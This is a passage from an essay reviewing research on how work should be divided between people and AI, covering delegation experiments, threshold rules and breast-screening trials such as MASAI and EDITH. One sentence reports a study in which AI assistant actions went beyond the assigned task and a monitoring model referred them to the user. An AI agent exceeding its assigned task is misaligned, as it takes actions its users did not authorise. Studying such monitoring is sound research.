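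Language models divide work better when it is visible who has the relevant advantage. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model and a person a marker each in a small maze and told them to get either marker to a target in as few turns as possible. On each turn the model chose whether to move its own marker or give the move to the person. In some games the two markers' shortest routes were the same length, and in others one was two steps shorter. The model was given the whole maze but had to work out the distances.

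The researchers first had each model attempt mazes alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, Command A+ and Qwen 3.8 27B solved nearly all of them, but Command R solved only 22 per cent. In the shared games, the three capable models almost always made the move themselves when the person had no advantage. When the person was closer, they gave the person the first move in 77.5 to 82.5 per cent of games. Command R involved the person most of the time, largely regardless of who was closer.

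Three of the four models allocated moves sensibly, though even they missed the person's advantage in about one game in five. The four human players were authors of the paper, and no human allocated moves for comparison. Unlike settling claims, comparing two routes on a map does not require a model to know when its own answers are wrong, an ability that Barkan and colleagues found weak in language models.

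### Evidence from outside the laboratory

People who label photographs for 5 cents have little practice in dividing up work, but radiologists often choose what to read next. In *Discretionary Task Ordering*, Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2018) examined how well radiologists do this, using 2.4 million diagnoses by doctors who were given an order of cases but could change it. The doctors tended to group similar cases and to read the quick ones first, and they reordered more as they gained experience. Because cases reached the doctors' queues at random, the researchers could separate the effect of reordering from that of having a difficult queue.

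Reordering made the doctors less productive, especially when they read the shortest cases first. They were also less productive when they grouped similar cases themselves, but more productive when similar cases happened to arrive together. So repetition helps, but searching the queue for similar cases takes more time than it saves. Health Imaging, a trade publication, quotes the researchers' estimate that keeping to the given order would have saved 2,494 hours a year and raised annual profits by 3 per cent.

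This supports the earlier point that software can save people the time they spend sorting work. But the study is indirect evidence for the first premise, because the doctors chose the order of their cases, not who would read them. It also measured speed rather than accuracy, and compared the doctors' choices with a prescribed order that didn't involve AI. The doctors lost less time as they gained experience.

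To justify dividing work between people and AI on accuracy, a combination has to outperform whichever of the two is better alone. To support machine allocation, it has to outperform a combination in which people allocate the work. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which found that human-AI systems passed an easier test, outperforming humans alone on average. People with the delegation button also scored a little higher than people without it, but they still did worse than the AI alone.

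Ju and Aral randomly assigned 2,234 people to create advertisements for a think tank's report with either another person or an AI agent, and let them decide how much work to delegate. Both kinds of partner could write text, choose images and edit the shared draft. Teams with an AI produced 50 per cent more advertisements per worker and better text, while teams of two people produced better images. People delegated 17 per cent more work to an AI partner than to a human one.

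Teams that delegated more to the AI produced better text but not better images, and their advertisements resembled each other more. These teams greatly increased their output without a machine allocating their work. It is less clear whether they delegated the right parts, because the link between delegation and quality is a correlation and the AI didn't divide the work in any group.

### Whether people can learn to delegate

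One objection to the photograph experiment is that its participants were untrained and knew little about the AI. If a short course or a better display fixed the problem, an office could easily let people keep deciding who does which work. The experiment with 453 people tried one such fix by giving participants advice, but the gain of 1.9 points was not statistically significant.

In 2021, Fügener and colleagues also tested feedback by showing 141 people their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after each photograph. Feedback made little difference. These people got 54.4 per cent right and handed 12.4 per cent of the photographs to the AI, compared with 53.4 and 12.0 per cent for people without feedback. But this was a weak test. Accuracy was about 20 points lower than in the earlier experiments with the same photographs, which the researchers attribute to careless work by online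 participants during the pandemic, and people who aren't paying attention are unlikely to learn from feedback. Participants could have gained more than 20 points by giving every photograph to the AI, so poor metaknowledge cannot fully explain their results.

Knowing more about AI in general may not help much either. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* reports that Pinski and colleagues found that people who know more about AI follow their own assessments more closely when they delegate. But the people in the photograph experiment already did that fairly well, and their assessments were the problem.

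Information about the particular AI and the particular task looks more promising. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (Spitzer and colleagues, 2024) found that giving people such information when they decided which cases to hand to an AI significantly improved the human-AI team's performance. People also delegated differently depending on the kind of information they had. A statistically significant improvement can be small, so this result alone does not show that informed people can match a machine allocator. It is consistent with the photograph experiment, where people knew only an overall accuracy figure and could not tell which photographs the AI was likely to get wrong.

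People also have to keep such information up to date. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used what appeared to be a single AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI was a simulation with a different fixed accuracy on each task. After seeing it succeed or fail, people changed their estimate of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence warranted. They also carried their impressions over to the next task, although the AI's accuracy on one task did not predict its accuracy on another. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

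People's choice to rely on the AI depended mainly on their beliefs about the AI, and less on how confident they were in themselves. An assessor who has watched an AI handle windscreen claims well might therefore trust it too much with liability claims, even if she knows her own limits.

The best evidence that people can delegate well comes from quiz players. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from 16 agents built on language models. In one part of the game, a moderator read clues from hard to easy, and any player or AI could interrupt with an answer. A wrong interruption shut the whole team out of the question and could also lose the team 5 points. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game, so at each opportunity they had to decide whether it would gain or lose them points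 on the remaining questions.

Eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active. The researchers estimate that the teams captured 79 per cent of the gain available to someone who knew in advance how every question would go. But only 9 per cent of the muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73 per cent came too late, often after the AI had lost the team points. One strong team muted too readily and did worse as a result.

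The players were also better than the agents at judging when they could answer correctly. They were wrong on 20.0 per cent of their interruptions, and the agents on 29.4 per cent. The comparison is rough, since a player who waits for easier clues will make fewer mistakes. In another part of the game, teams gave their own answer before they saw the agents' suggestions. When a team and an agent disagreed, using the agent's stated confidence to choose between their answers picked the right one at close to chance, so a router that relied on that confidence would have allocated those questions badly.

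The teams improved over the tournament as well. When their two AI teammates disagreed, the teams picked the correct answer 27.1 per cent of the time at first and 75.0 per cent later. This skill differs slightly from delegation, because the teams could read both answers and the explanations before choosing.

The quiz players were experts who cared about winning, the researchers had commissioned questions that exploited known weaknesses of AI, and the agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed. All of this would tend to make people more useful. Even so, the results contradict the idea that people are bad delegators by nature. The quiz players had watched each AI succeed and fail in public, and to decide whether to mute it, they had to judge its record over many questions. The people labelling photographs did worst at judging their own knowledge,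 which they had to do again for every photograph.

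## Rules set by people and routing decided case by case

Muting an AI is close to setting a rule, because it applies to every remaining question. The quiz players did this fairly well, unlike the people who delegated photographs one at a time, so people might divide work better by setting rules than by choosing case by case. If they do, whether people or AI should decide who does which work depends on how much the rules leave to the AI.

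### Four steps from human to machine allocation

1. People assign whole categories. Windscreen claims go to the AI and liability claims go to the assessors.
2. People set a threshold on the AI's score. The AI keeps any claim on which its confidence is at least 85 per cent.
3. People set the costs and a learned rule does the rest. The head of claims puts a price on a wrong refusal, a wrong approval and an hour of an assessor's time, and a router trained on past claims decides who gets each new one.
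4. An agent decides with no stated rule. The head of claims tells a language model to get the claims settled and to use the assessors where it needs them.

With a category rule, anyone who knows what a claim is about also knows who will handle it. The head of claims can change one line of the policy and foresee which claims will be reassigned. *SCAN* (Tsim and Gutoreva, 2026) proposes a scheme of this kind for people who use generative AI. It sorts tasks by whether the person could do them alone, with help or not at all, and reserves a "non-negotiable" group, such as personnel decisions and ethical reviews, for people however capable the AI is. The paper doesn't test the scheme, which depends on people judging their own abilities accurately. The photograph experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do.

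A threshold is just as easy to read, and the office can count how many claims fell on each side of it last month. But nobody can say where a particular claim will go without running the AI on it.

Prices are harder to translate into allocations. The head of claims is entitled to make the value judgements they express, but he can't tell from them which claims will reach an assessor. If he wants people to decide every injury claim, he has to either add a category rule or hope that the prices he sets produce that result.

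With the agent, he can read his own instruction and a log of what the agent did. The agent may explain why it kept a claim, but it doesn't have to follow the same reasoning on the next one. He can reword the instruction, but he can only find out what effect that has by trying it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* recommends letting users set points where an agent must stop for approval, which in effect puts a category rule on top of the agent's discretion.

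### What general rules offer and what they waste

An insurer can publish a rule that a person decides every injury claim. Customers can then object to the rule before it affects them, an assessor can check whether the office followed it, and its author can be asked to defend it. A customer who learns only that the AI was 91 per cent confident has much less basis for an objection. A general rule can also rest on reasons other than accuracy, as Tsim and Gutoreva's non-negotiable group does.

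The main argument for routing case by case is that categories are coarse. In the earlier office, which had 800 routine and 200 unusual claims, the AI was right on 95 per cent of routine claims and 60 per cent of unusual ones, while the assessors were right on 90 and 85 per cent. Suppose the office sorts claims only into motor and home, with 500 of each, and 50 of the motor claims and 150 of the home claims are unusual.

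| | AI gets right | Assessors get right |
|---|---|---|
| 500 motor claims | 457.5 | 447.5 |
| 500 home claims | 422.5 | 442.5 |

The best category rule gives motor claims to the AI and home claims to the assessors, which produces 900 correct decisions. The assessors alone would make 890, and sorting every claim correctly would raise the total to 930. The category rule misses three quarters of the possible gain because it sends 50 unusual claims to the AI and 350 routine ones to the assessors.

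Someone also has to define the categories before the claims arrive. Tomašev and colleagues argue that rigid procedures suit stable conditions, but that under uncertain conditions people should be brought in as the need arises rather than at fixed checkpoints. An AI can decide when to bring someone in without a written rule, at least in simple settings. In the user study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a model reviewed 18 actions by an AI assistant one at a time and referred 10 to the user, including all 7 that went beyond the assigned task. But an AI's confidence is least reliable in unfamiliar cases, and a policy can cover those with a default that sends anything not on the list to a person.

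### A safe category with rare, costly exceptions

Suppose the office receives 400 small water-damage claims a year, all from leaking pipes, and in four of them the leak has begun to undermine the foundations. A mistake on an ordinary claim costs £200, missing the foundation damage costs £30,000, and an assessor's time costs £20 per claim.

| | AI decides all 400 | Assessors decide all 400 |
|---|---|---|
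| Mistakes on ordinary claims | 8 | 20 |
| Foundation damage missed | 4 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 94.75% |
| Cost of mistakes | £121,600 | £34,000 |
| Cost of assessors' time | £0 | £8,000 |

A category rule based on accuracy would give these claims to the AI and cost the office nearly three times as much as leaving them with the assessors.

Per-case routing could do better than either. If the AI sends the assessors the 40 claims it is least sure about, and the four dangerous ones are among them, the assessors catch three and the total cost drops below £33,000. But on a claim form, a leak that is undermining a wall may look like any other leak. In that case, the AI is confident about all four and keeps them, and the total cost stays above £120,000.

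Lowering the AI's share a little would not fix this. Sending a claim to an assessor costs £20, plus about £6 because assessors make more ordinary mistakes. If the foundations are damaged, sending it saves three quarters of £30,000 on average, so it is worth doing whenever the chance of damage is above roughly 1 in 860. The average chance in this category is 1 in 100, so the AI should keep a claim only if it can tell that the claim is almost nine times safer than average. Four known cases a year are too few for the office to check whether the AI can do that. Until the office has better evidence, it should give the whole category to the assessors.

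*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) supports this caution. It proves that, without further assumptions, no strategy for combining the predictions of several people or AIs is reliable if it truly draws on more than one of them. A single person or AI can safely decide the "obvious" cases, but high confidence does not make a case obvious in the required sense.

The office might also write a narrower rule instead of choosing between the whole category and the AI's score. If a surveyor knows that foundation damage usually shows up as cracks in a wall, the head of claims can send every water claim that mentions cracks to an assessor. This rule uses knowledge that may not be in the AI's training data, and it applies however confident the AI is.

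### Experiments in which people wrote the rules

*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tested whether ordinary people can write rules like this. In conditional delegation, people decide in advance which kinds of case they trust an AI with, and the AI acts only on those. The researchers recruited 240 people through Mechanical Turk and asked each to choose at least ten keywords for finding abusive comments. For 180 of them, the AI would report only comments that contained a keyword and that it judged abusive. These participants could search the comments and see the AI's judgements before settling on a word. The other 60 wrote plain keyword rules that reported every comment containing the word, as volunteer moderators on Reddit already do with a tool called AutoModerator.

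The researchers mainly measured precision, the share of reported comments that were abusive. On comments from Wikipedia, the source of the AI's training data, conditional delegation was more precise than both the AI alone and the plain keyword rules. Even "you", which would have been useless as a plain keyword rule, worked well in conditional delegation because the AI was good at telling personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word.

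On Reddit comments, where the AI was much weaker, people's rules still made it more precise than it was alone, but they did not beat plain keyword rules. When the researchers counted all of each person's keywords together, participants who saw a list of the words that most influenced the AI did worse than those who wrote plain rules. The participants who saw the list had probably copied common swear words from it without checking how Reddit users use them.

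A higher threshold would not have made the AI reliable on Reddit. Even when it reported only comments it scored at 0.93 or above, 42 per cent of its reports were wrong. The researchers had also tried a version of the AI on a real Reddit forum, and the moderators asked them to shut it down because of false reports.

In about ten minutes each, the participants showed that people without expertise in AI can find areas where an AI is trustworthy. They were worse at judging how much their rules had achieved. Their confidence in the rules averaged 3.7 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between Wikipedia and Reddit. The study also does not show how such rules compare with deciding case by case which comments to send to people, since no person reviewed the comments that fell outside the rules.

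### A rule derived from what people do

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, derived a threshold rule from measurements of how people behave. They had 1,501 people each judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. Participants could look things up, and they saw OpenAI's GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates against the correct answers.

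Let $x$ be the AI's estimate and $V(x)$ the share of statements that people get right after seeing it. An AI that follows its own estimate is right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$. The AI should therefore decide whenever

$$V(x) < \max(x,\, 1-x)$$

People did worse than the AI when its estimate was below 0.33 or above 0.69, so the rule gives those statements to the AI and the rest to people. At an estimate of 0.5, where the AI does no better than chance, people were right 62 per cent of the time.

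The researchers published their plan for a second stage, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), before testing the rule and several alternatives on 2,000 new people.

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the estimate | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
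| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% |

In this experiment, unlike the photograph one, people worked only on the cases the rule gave them. The rule beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, a small but statistically clear gain, and beat letting people decide everything with the AI's help by 2.6 points. It also reduced the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the AI's estimate on their share of the statements made no detectable difference. The same may be true for professional radiologists. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) concludes that, unless radiologists can correct their mistakes in using AI predictions, it is best to give each case to a person or to the AI, but rarely to a person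 assisted by AI.

People wasted the AI's advice mainly because they trusted their own information too much. In the first stage, 29 per cent of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. A policy that let them overrule the AI whenever they felt certain would have brought many of these errors back.

As in the photograph experiment, the researchers set the rule and the AI had no discretion. The researchers can explain both thresholds by citing the cases where people do worse than the AI, but the participants had no say in either threshold.

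### When a threshold gives people control

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with web access, replaced GPT-4o. The thresholds would stay at 0.33 and 0.69, but people would decide 13.9 per cent of the statements instead of 45.5 per cent. The predicted gain over the AI alone would be less than half a point. That gain is too small to trust, because the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key.

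A claims office that upgraded its AI in the same way could cut its assessors' share of the work by more than two thirds without changing its policy. The threshold set by the head of claims would not guarantee any particular amount of human judgement.

The effect of moving a threshold can be just as hard to predict. In the office where the AI was 98, 80 or 50 per cent confident, raising the threshold from 55 to 75 per cent changes nothing, but raising it from 79 to 81 per cent sends 250 more claims to the assessors. Real scores are more spread out but still cluster. Most of the statements Sol would leave to people lie close to one of the thresholds, so a small adjustment would reassign many of them and hardly affect accuracy.

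The head of claims can find out which claims would move by running last year's claims through the AI at both settings. To learn whether the move would help, he also needs to know how well the assessors would do on claims the AI now handles, which ordinary records don't show. He would have to send a random sample of those claims to the assessors and compare the decisions with a reliable answer. He should also break the results down by type of customer, because in Mozannar and Sontag's test, dividing tweets by confidence widened the gap in wrong flags between dialects.

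If he does this and has the power to act on the results, he exercises real control by choosing the threshold, even though he never sees most of the claims. If he keeps 0.9 because the vendor suggested it, he can still change the number but has no basis for choosing a better one.

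## Breast screening where an AI decides how many radiologists read a mammogram

Breast screening researchers have tested a threshold as thoroughly as the head of claims would need to, which few organisations do. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden, they used a cut-off on an AI's risk score to determine whether one radiologist or two read a woman's mammogram (breast X-ray). About 106,000 women took part, and the researchers followed them for two years to find cancers that screening had missed.

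In most European programmes two radiologists read every screening mammogram, which is called double reading. If either suspects cancer, radiologists may look at the images again in a consensus meeting before the programme clears the woman or recalls her for more tests. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues), the first report from MASAI, cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, radiologists do about 2,300 second readings to find one more cancer.

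An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than the ones screening finds, so a good programme has few of them. But not every interval cancer is a radiologist's mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They could see signs of cancer in 31 per cent and nothing suspicious in the rest. A second radiologist could therefore have caught at most about a third of those cancers.

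### How MASAI divided the reading

A computer assigned each examination at random to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. The AI was Transpara, a commercial system from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. In the AI-supported group, the work went as follows:

1. The AI gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Examinations that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those that scored 10 went to two.
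3. The radiologists could see the score. If it was 8 or more, they read the images unaided and then looked again with the AI's marks on suspicious areas.
4. The AI flagged roughly the top 1 per cent as extra high risk. The radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
5. Radiologists made every decision to recall, and could first refer a difficult examination to a consensus meeting.

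People had fixed the cut-off in advance, so this is the second step on the scale from human to machine allocation. The design also had a safe default, because any examination that the AI failed to score got standard double reading. That happened to 306 of the first 39,996 women in the AI-supported group. The others divided like this:

| Risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
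|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The score sorted examinations by cancer risk very well. Radiologists found about one cancer for every 14 examinations scored 10, and about one for every 5,000 scored 1 to 7. The scale's designers had meant each score to cover about a tenth of examinations, but only 7 per cent of these women's examinations scored 10, so the same cut-off led to fewer second readings in this population than the design implied.

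The table leaves out the cancers that nobody found at screening. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same version of the AI, run on old mammograms, gave only 45 per cent of interval cancers a score of 10. More than half of the cancers that screening had missed were in the score range where MASAI removed a reader. Only a count of later interval cancers could show whether removing that reader did harm.

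### More cancers found, and no clear change in those missed

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reported the final results for all 105,934 women. The table combines these results with the detection rates for the same women.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
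|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found. ScreenPoint Medical's *AI enhanced mammography screening significantly improves breast cancer detection* reports that screening with AI support found 338 cancers, and 82 interval cancers followed, so sensitivity was 338 out of 420, or 80.5 per cent. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared.

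*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review by Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), found a statistically significant 29 per cent increase in detection, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 9 to 51 per cent.

Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept AI-supported reading if it led to at most 20 per cent more interval cancers than double reading. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. AI-supported reading therefore passed this test of non-inferiority, but only just, and the trial did not show that it reduced interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "Fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower, at 82 against 93, but a difference of 11 could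 easily be chance. The same caution applies to the smaller numbers of large and aggressive interval cancers.

The extra cancers found also outnumber the interval cancers avoided. The reported sensitivity implies that standard screening found about 262 cancers, 76 fewer than screening with AI support. The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the computer assigned the women at random, both groups should have begun with about the same number of cancers. Therefore, a later screening might have caught most of the extra cancers, or they might never have caused harm.

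Lång and colleagues raise the second possibility for in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Among the first 80,000 women, screening found 60 of these cancers with AI support and 38 without. All of them count toward sensitivity, although Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers alone. Results from the women's next screenings would help show how many of the extra cancers were simply found earlier.

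Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings in the group with AI support than in the group without it (46,345 against 83,231). Lång and colleagues estimate that this would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work at 50 examinations an hour.

### How much of this came from the allocation

Besides deciding how many radiologists read each mammogram, the AI marked suspicious areas, showed radiologists its risk scores and flagged the women at highest risk. The trial tested all of this together. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew an examination was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk.

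Removing the second reader from 92 per cent of examinations should reduce detection slightly, since two readers find more cancers than one. The extra detections therefore probably came from the marks, the scores and the instruction about the top 1 per cent. Radiologists treated that instruction as advice, recalling 189 of the 490 women the AI had flagged, and 136 of those 189 had cancer. The allocation accounts for the saving in work. It might also have helped detection if radiologists paid more attention when they had fewer images to read, but the trial did not measure this.

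In MASAI's comparison group, two radiologists read every examination, so nobody chose which ones needed a second reading, and the trial could not compare the AI's choices with a human's. A direct test would need a group in which one radiologist read each examination and asked for a second reading when in doubt. Consensus meetings gave radiologists in both groups a similar option, but neither group relied on it alone. MASAI is strong evidence that an AI's score can identify examinations where a second reader adds little, but not that it identifies them better than radiologists would.

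MASAI also never let the AI decide a case. If the AI scored a woman's mammogram too low, one radiologist read it instead of two. That radiologist made the decision alone and might be blamed for a missed cancer. In the photograph experiment, by contrast, the AI's answer was final for every photograph it kept.

Some features of the trial limit how widely its results apply. One centre did all the reading, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine. Fourteen of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years' could read alone. The radiologists knew which group they were reading for, because each rolled a die before every session to find out. In the standard group, the second reader could see the first reader's verdict, as is usual in that region. Two independent readings might have found more cancers.

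### When radiologists choose whether to use the AI

In Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists could choose whether to use AI, but not who would read each mammogram. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed screening of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every examination independently, and each could use either ordinary software or a viewer with AI. The viewer tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the AI rated as highly suspicious, the viewer showed an alert prompting the radiologist to look again. The researchers counted an examination as AI-supported if at least one of its readers had used the AI viewer.

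After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, and recalled about the same share of women. The unadjusted rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. Radiologists had used the AI-supported viewer on 59 per cent of the examinations that the AI tagged as normal and on 53 per cent of the others, so the AI-supported group contained a smaller share of women likely to have cancer. The researchers corrected for this and for differences between readers. They found no sign of remaining bias in a test with a placebo in place of the AI, but more than half of the estimated gain depends on the correction. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the AI.

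Radiologists used the viewer somewhat more often for examinations tagged as normal, where it had least to offer because those examinations could not trigger an alert. The alerts were valuable, since radiologists saw 2,233 of them and accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women concerned had cancer. The radiologists' choice of when to use the viewer is a small clue about how people allocate an AI's help, but they may have wanted speed as well as accuracy, and the study had no group in which someone else made that choice.

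Eisemann and colleagues also timed the readings made with the viewer. Examinations tagged as normal took 39 seconds on average, and the others took 67. Those tagged as normal made up 59 per cent of the AI-supported group, so removing them all would save only about 46 per cent of the reading time. MASAI counted readings instead of hours and removed second readings only for lower-risk examinations, so it probably saved less than 44 per cent of radiologists' time.

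### AI as a second or third reader

A programme can also have the AI replace one of the two radiologists for every mammogram, so there is no need to decide whether one or two radiologists should read it. The ScreenTrustCAD study tested this on 55,581 women in Stockholm, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*. Two radiologists and an AI read each woman's mammograms, so the researchers could compare different combinations of readers.

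*ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations on AI (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025), summarises the results. One radiologist plus the AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, with 44 per cent less work. The AI alone was non-inferior to two radiologists, and two radiologists plus the AI found the most cancers.

That saving is the same as MASAI's, but it came from assigning one radiologist and one AI to every mammogram. The two studies used different AI systems and hospitals, so the match may be a coincidence. Even so, it suggests that a programme might save as much by giving the AI a fixed role as by using its score to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. The AI would still affect how people spend their time, because its flags would send some examinations to a consensus meeting.

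Adding the AI as a third reader helps find more cancers but increases the work. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) did this for 15,356 German women in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, using what the manufacturer says is the same algorithm as in MASAI. The two radiologists reading each mammogram found 105 cancers, and the AI's flags led to 10 more. Consensus meetings considered 2,264 examinations instead of 1,403, and the programme recalled 838 women instead of 689. Each extra cancer found therefore required discussing about 86 more examinations and recalling about 15 more women.

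### Letting the AI clear mammograms alone

The most radical proposal is for the AI to clear low-risk examinations without any human reading. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, radiologists did about two thirds of the AI-supported group's readings on examinations that the AI scored 1 to 7, and found six of the group's 244 cancers in them. If the AI had cleared those examinations, the programme would have missed at most those six cancers, or 2.5 per cent, and saved about 30,000 readings. At 50 readings an hour, that is about 100 hours of radiologists' time for each cancer. A programme with a long queue of women waiting for tests might find more cancers by using those hours elsewhere.

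PRAIM's researchers calculated what would have happened if the AI had cleared every examination it tagged as normal. They estimated that detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, and recalls 15 per cent lower. The programme would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers in the AI-supported group.

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested the idea prospectively. Its registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, proposed that radiologists read only examinations that scored above 7 on Transpara. The abstract on cancer.fr reports that 31,301 women took part and that radiologists' workload was 63.6 per cent lower. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that detection rose by 15 per cent and recalls by nearly as much. The AI can't find cancers in examinations it clears,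 so the gain must have come from its help with those that radiologists read. The trial also ran standard double reading in parallel for every woman, so no woman depended on the AI alone.

As in the water-damage example, a category that is safe on average can contain rare but serious exceptions. Thirteen of the 115 cancers in the German third-reader study scored below 10. Four of those were triple-negative, an aggressive type, and three of the four scored 7 or less. A rule that cleared every score up to 7 would have cleared those three women without anyone reading their mammograms. Lehnen and colleagues conclude that human readers remain essential. The numbers are small, though, and the average radiologist also missed some triple-negative cancers, finding 10 of 12 while the AI found 8.

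Checking such a rule once it was introduced would be slow, because radiologists found cancer in only about 1 in 5,000 women with scores of 1 to 7. A programme that rechecked one in 20 of the examinations its AI cleared would expect to find one missed cancer for every 100,000 it cleared. It could also wait for interval cancers to appear, but that takes years, and many would have been invisible to a radiologist anyway.

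### Where programmes stand in late 2026

Some programmes have started using AI before the evidence shows how best to use it. Lund University's announcement reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports adoption in Denmark too, and attributes the adoption largely to staff shortages.

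Professional advice is more cautious. Schiaffino and colleagues accept that AI could at least partly replace one of the two readers, but say the best way to introduce it is unknown. They want programmes to monitor the results closely, and treat AI as an optional aid that a radiologist may overrule without giving reasons. Ciurescu and colleagues support AI as a second reader and for triage, but oppose using it as an autonomous replacement. They also found that accuracy varied so much between studies that a programme should test an AI on its own population first. Their review covers work published up to the end of 2025, so it omits MASAI's interval-cancer results and the Córdoba results.

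The United Kingdom is running a larger trial before it decides. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced in November 2026 that recruitment had started in Cambridge, the first of 30 sites. The BBC had reported plans for an April 2025 start in BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*. The trial is called EDITH, for Early Detection using Information Technology in Health, and its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), plans for 660,000 women. Each clinic day falls at random into one of three groups:

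- Two people read every mammogram.
- One person reads it, and the AI replaces the second reader.
- The AI reads it first and sends it to one person or two, depending on the risk. If the risk is very high, the mammogram always goes to arbitration, where one or more further experts decide about recall.

Unlike MASAI, EDITH will test both a fixed role for the AI and allocation by the AI's score within the same programme. The main analysis compares each approach with double reading, not with the other. Each site uses one AI system, chosen at random from those approved for the trial, so the results should depend less on a single product. At least one person still reads every mammogram, and no group lets radiologists choose which mammograms get a second reader.

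The researchers will consider an AI arrangement a worthwhile improvement if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, the difference seen in MASAI's first report. They will accept up to two more recalls per 1,000. They also plan to record how readers' performance varies with experience, time on task and number of mammograms read, which could show whether radiologists read differently when an AI has selected their work. The first full results are due at the end of the four-year trial. The researchers will count interval cancers later, because they will track these for up to three years after each woman's screening.

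## Who should have the final say over the division of work

In MASAI, people chose the cut-off on the AI's risk score and could have changed it. The second premise of the argument for machine allocation is that whoever would get better results should allocate the work, unless the change would sacrifice something more important. If that is right, and later evidence showed that software would choose the cut-off better, people should probably leave the choice to the software.

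Human-centred automation is an approach to design whose central principle is that a human must keep final authority over the automation, and that only a human may decide how and when the division of work changes. *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (Billings, 1996) gives guidelines for applying this approach to aircraft, drawing on experience with highly automated planes, including many incidents and a few serious accidents.

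### What counts as final authority

Automation researchers often use a ten-level scale of automation, which the engineers Sheridan and Verplank introduced in 1978. At level 4 the computer suggests an action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the action before the computer goes ahead. At level 7 the computer acts first and then informs the human, and at level 10 it ignores the human. Inagaki argues that humans have final authority up to level 5 but lose it at level 6, where they can only veto.

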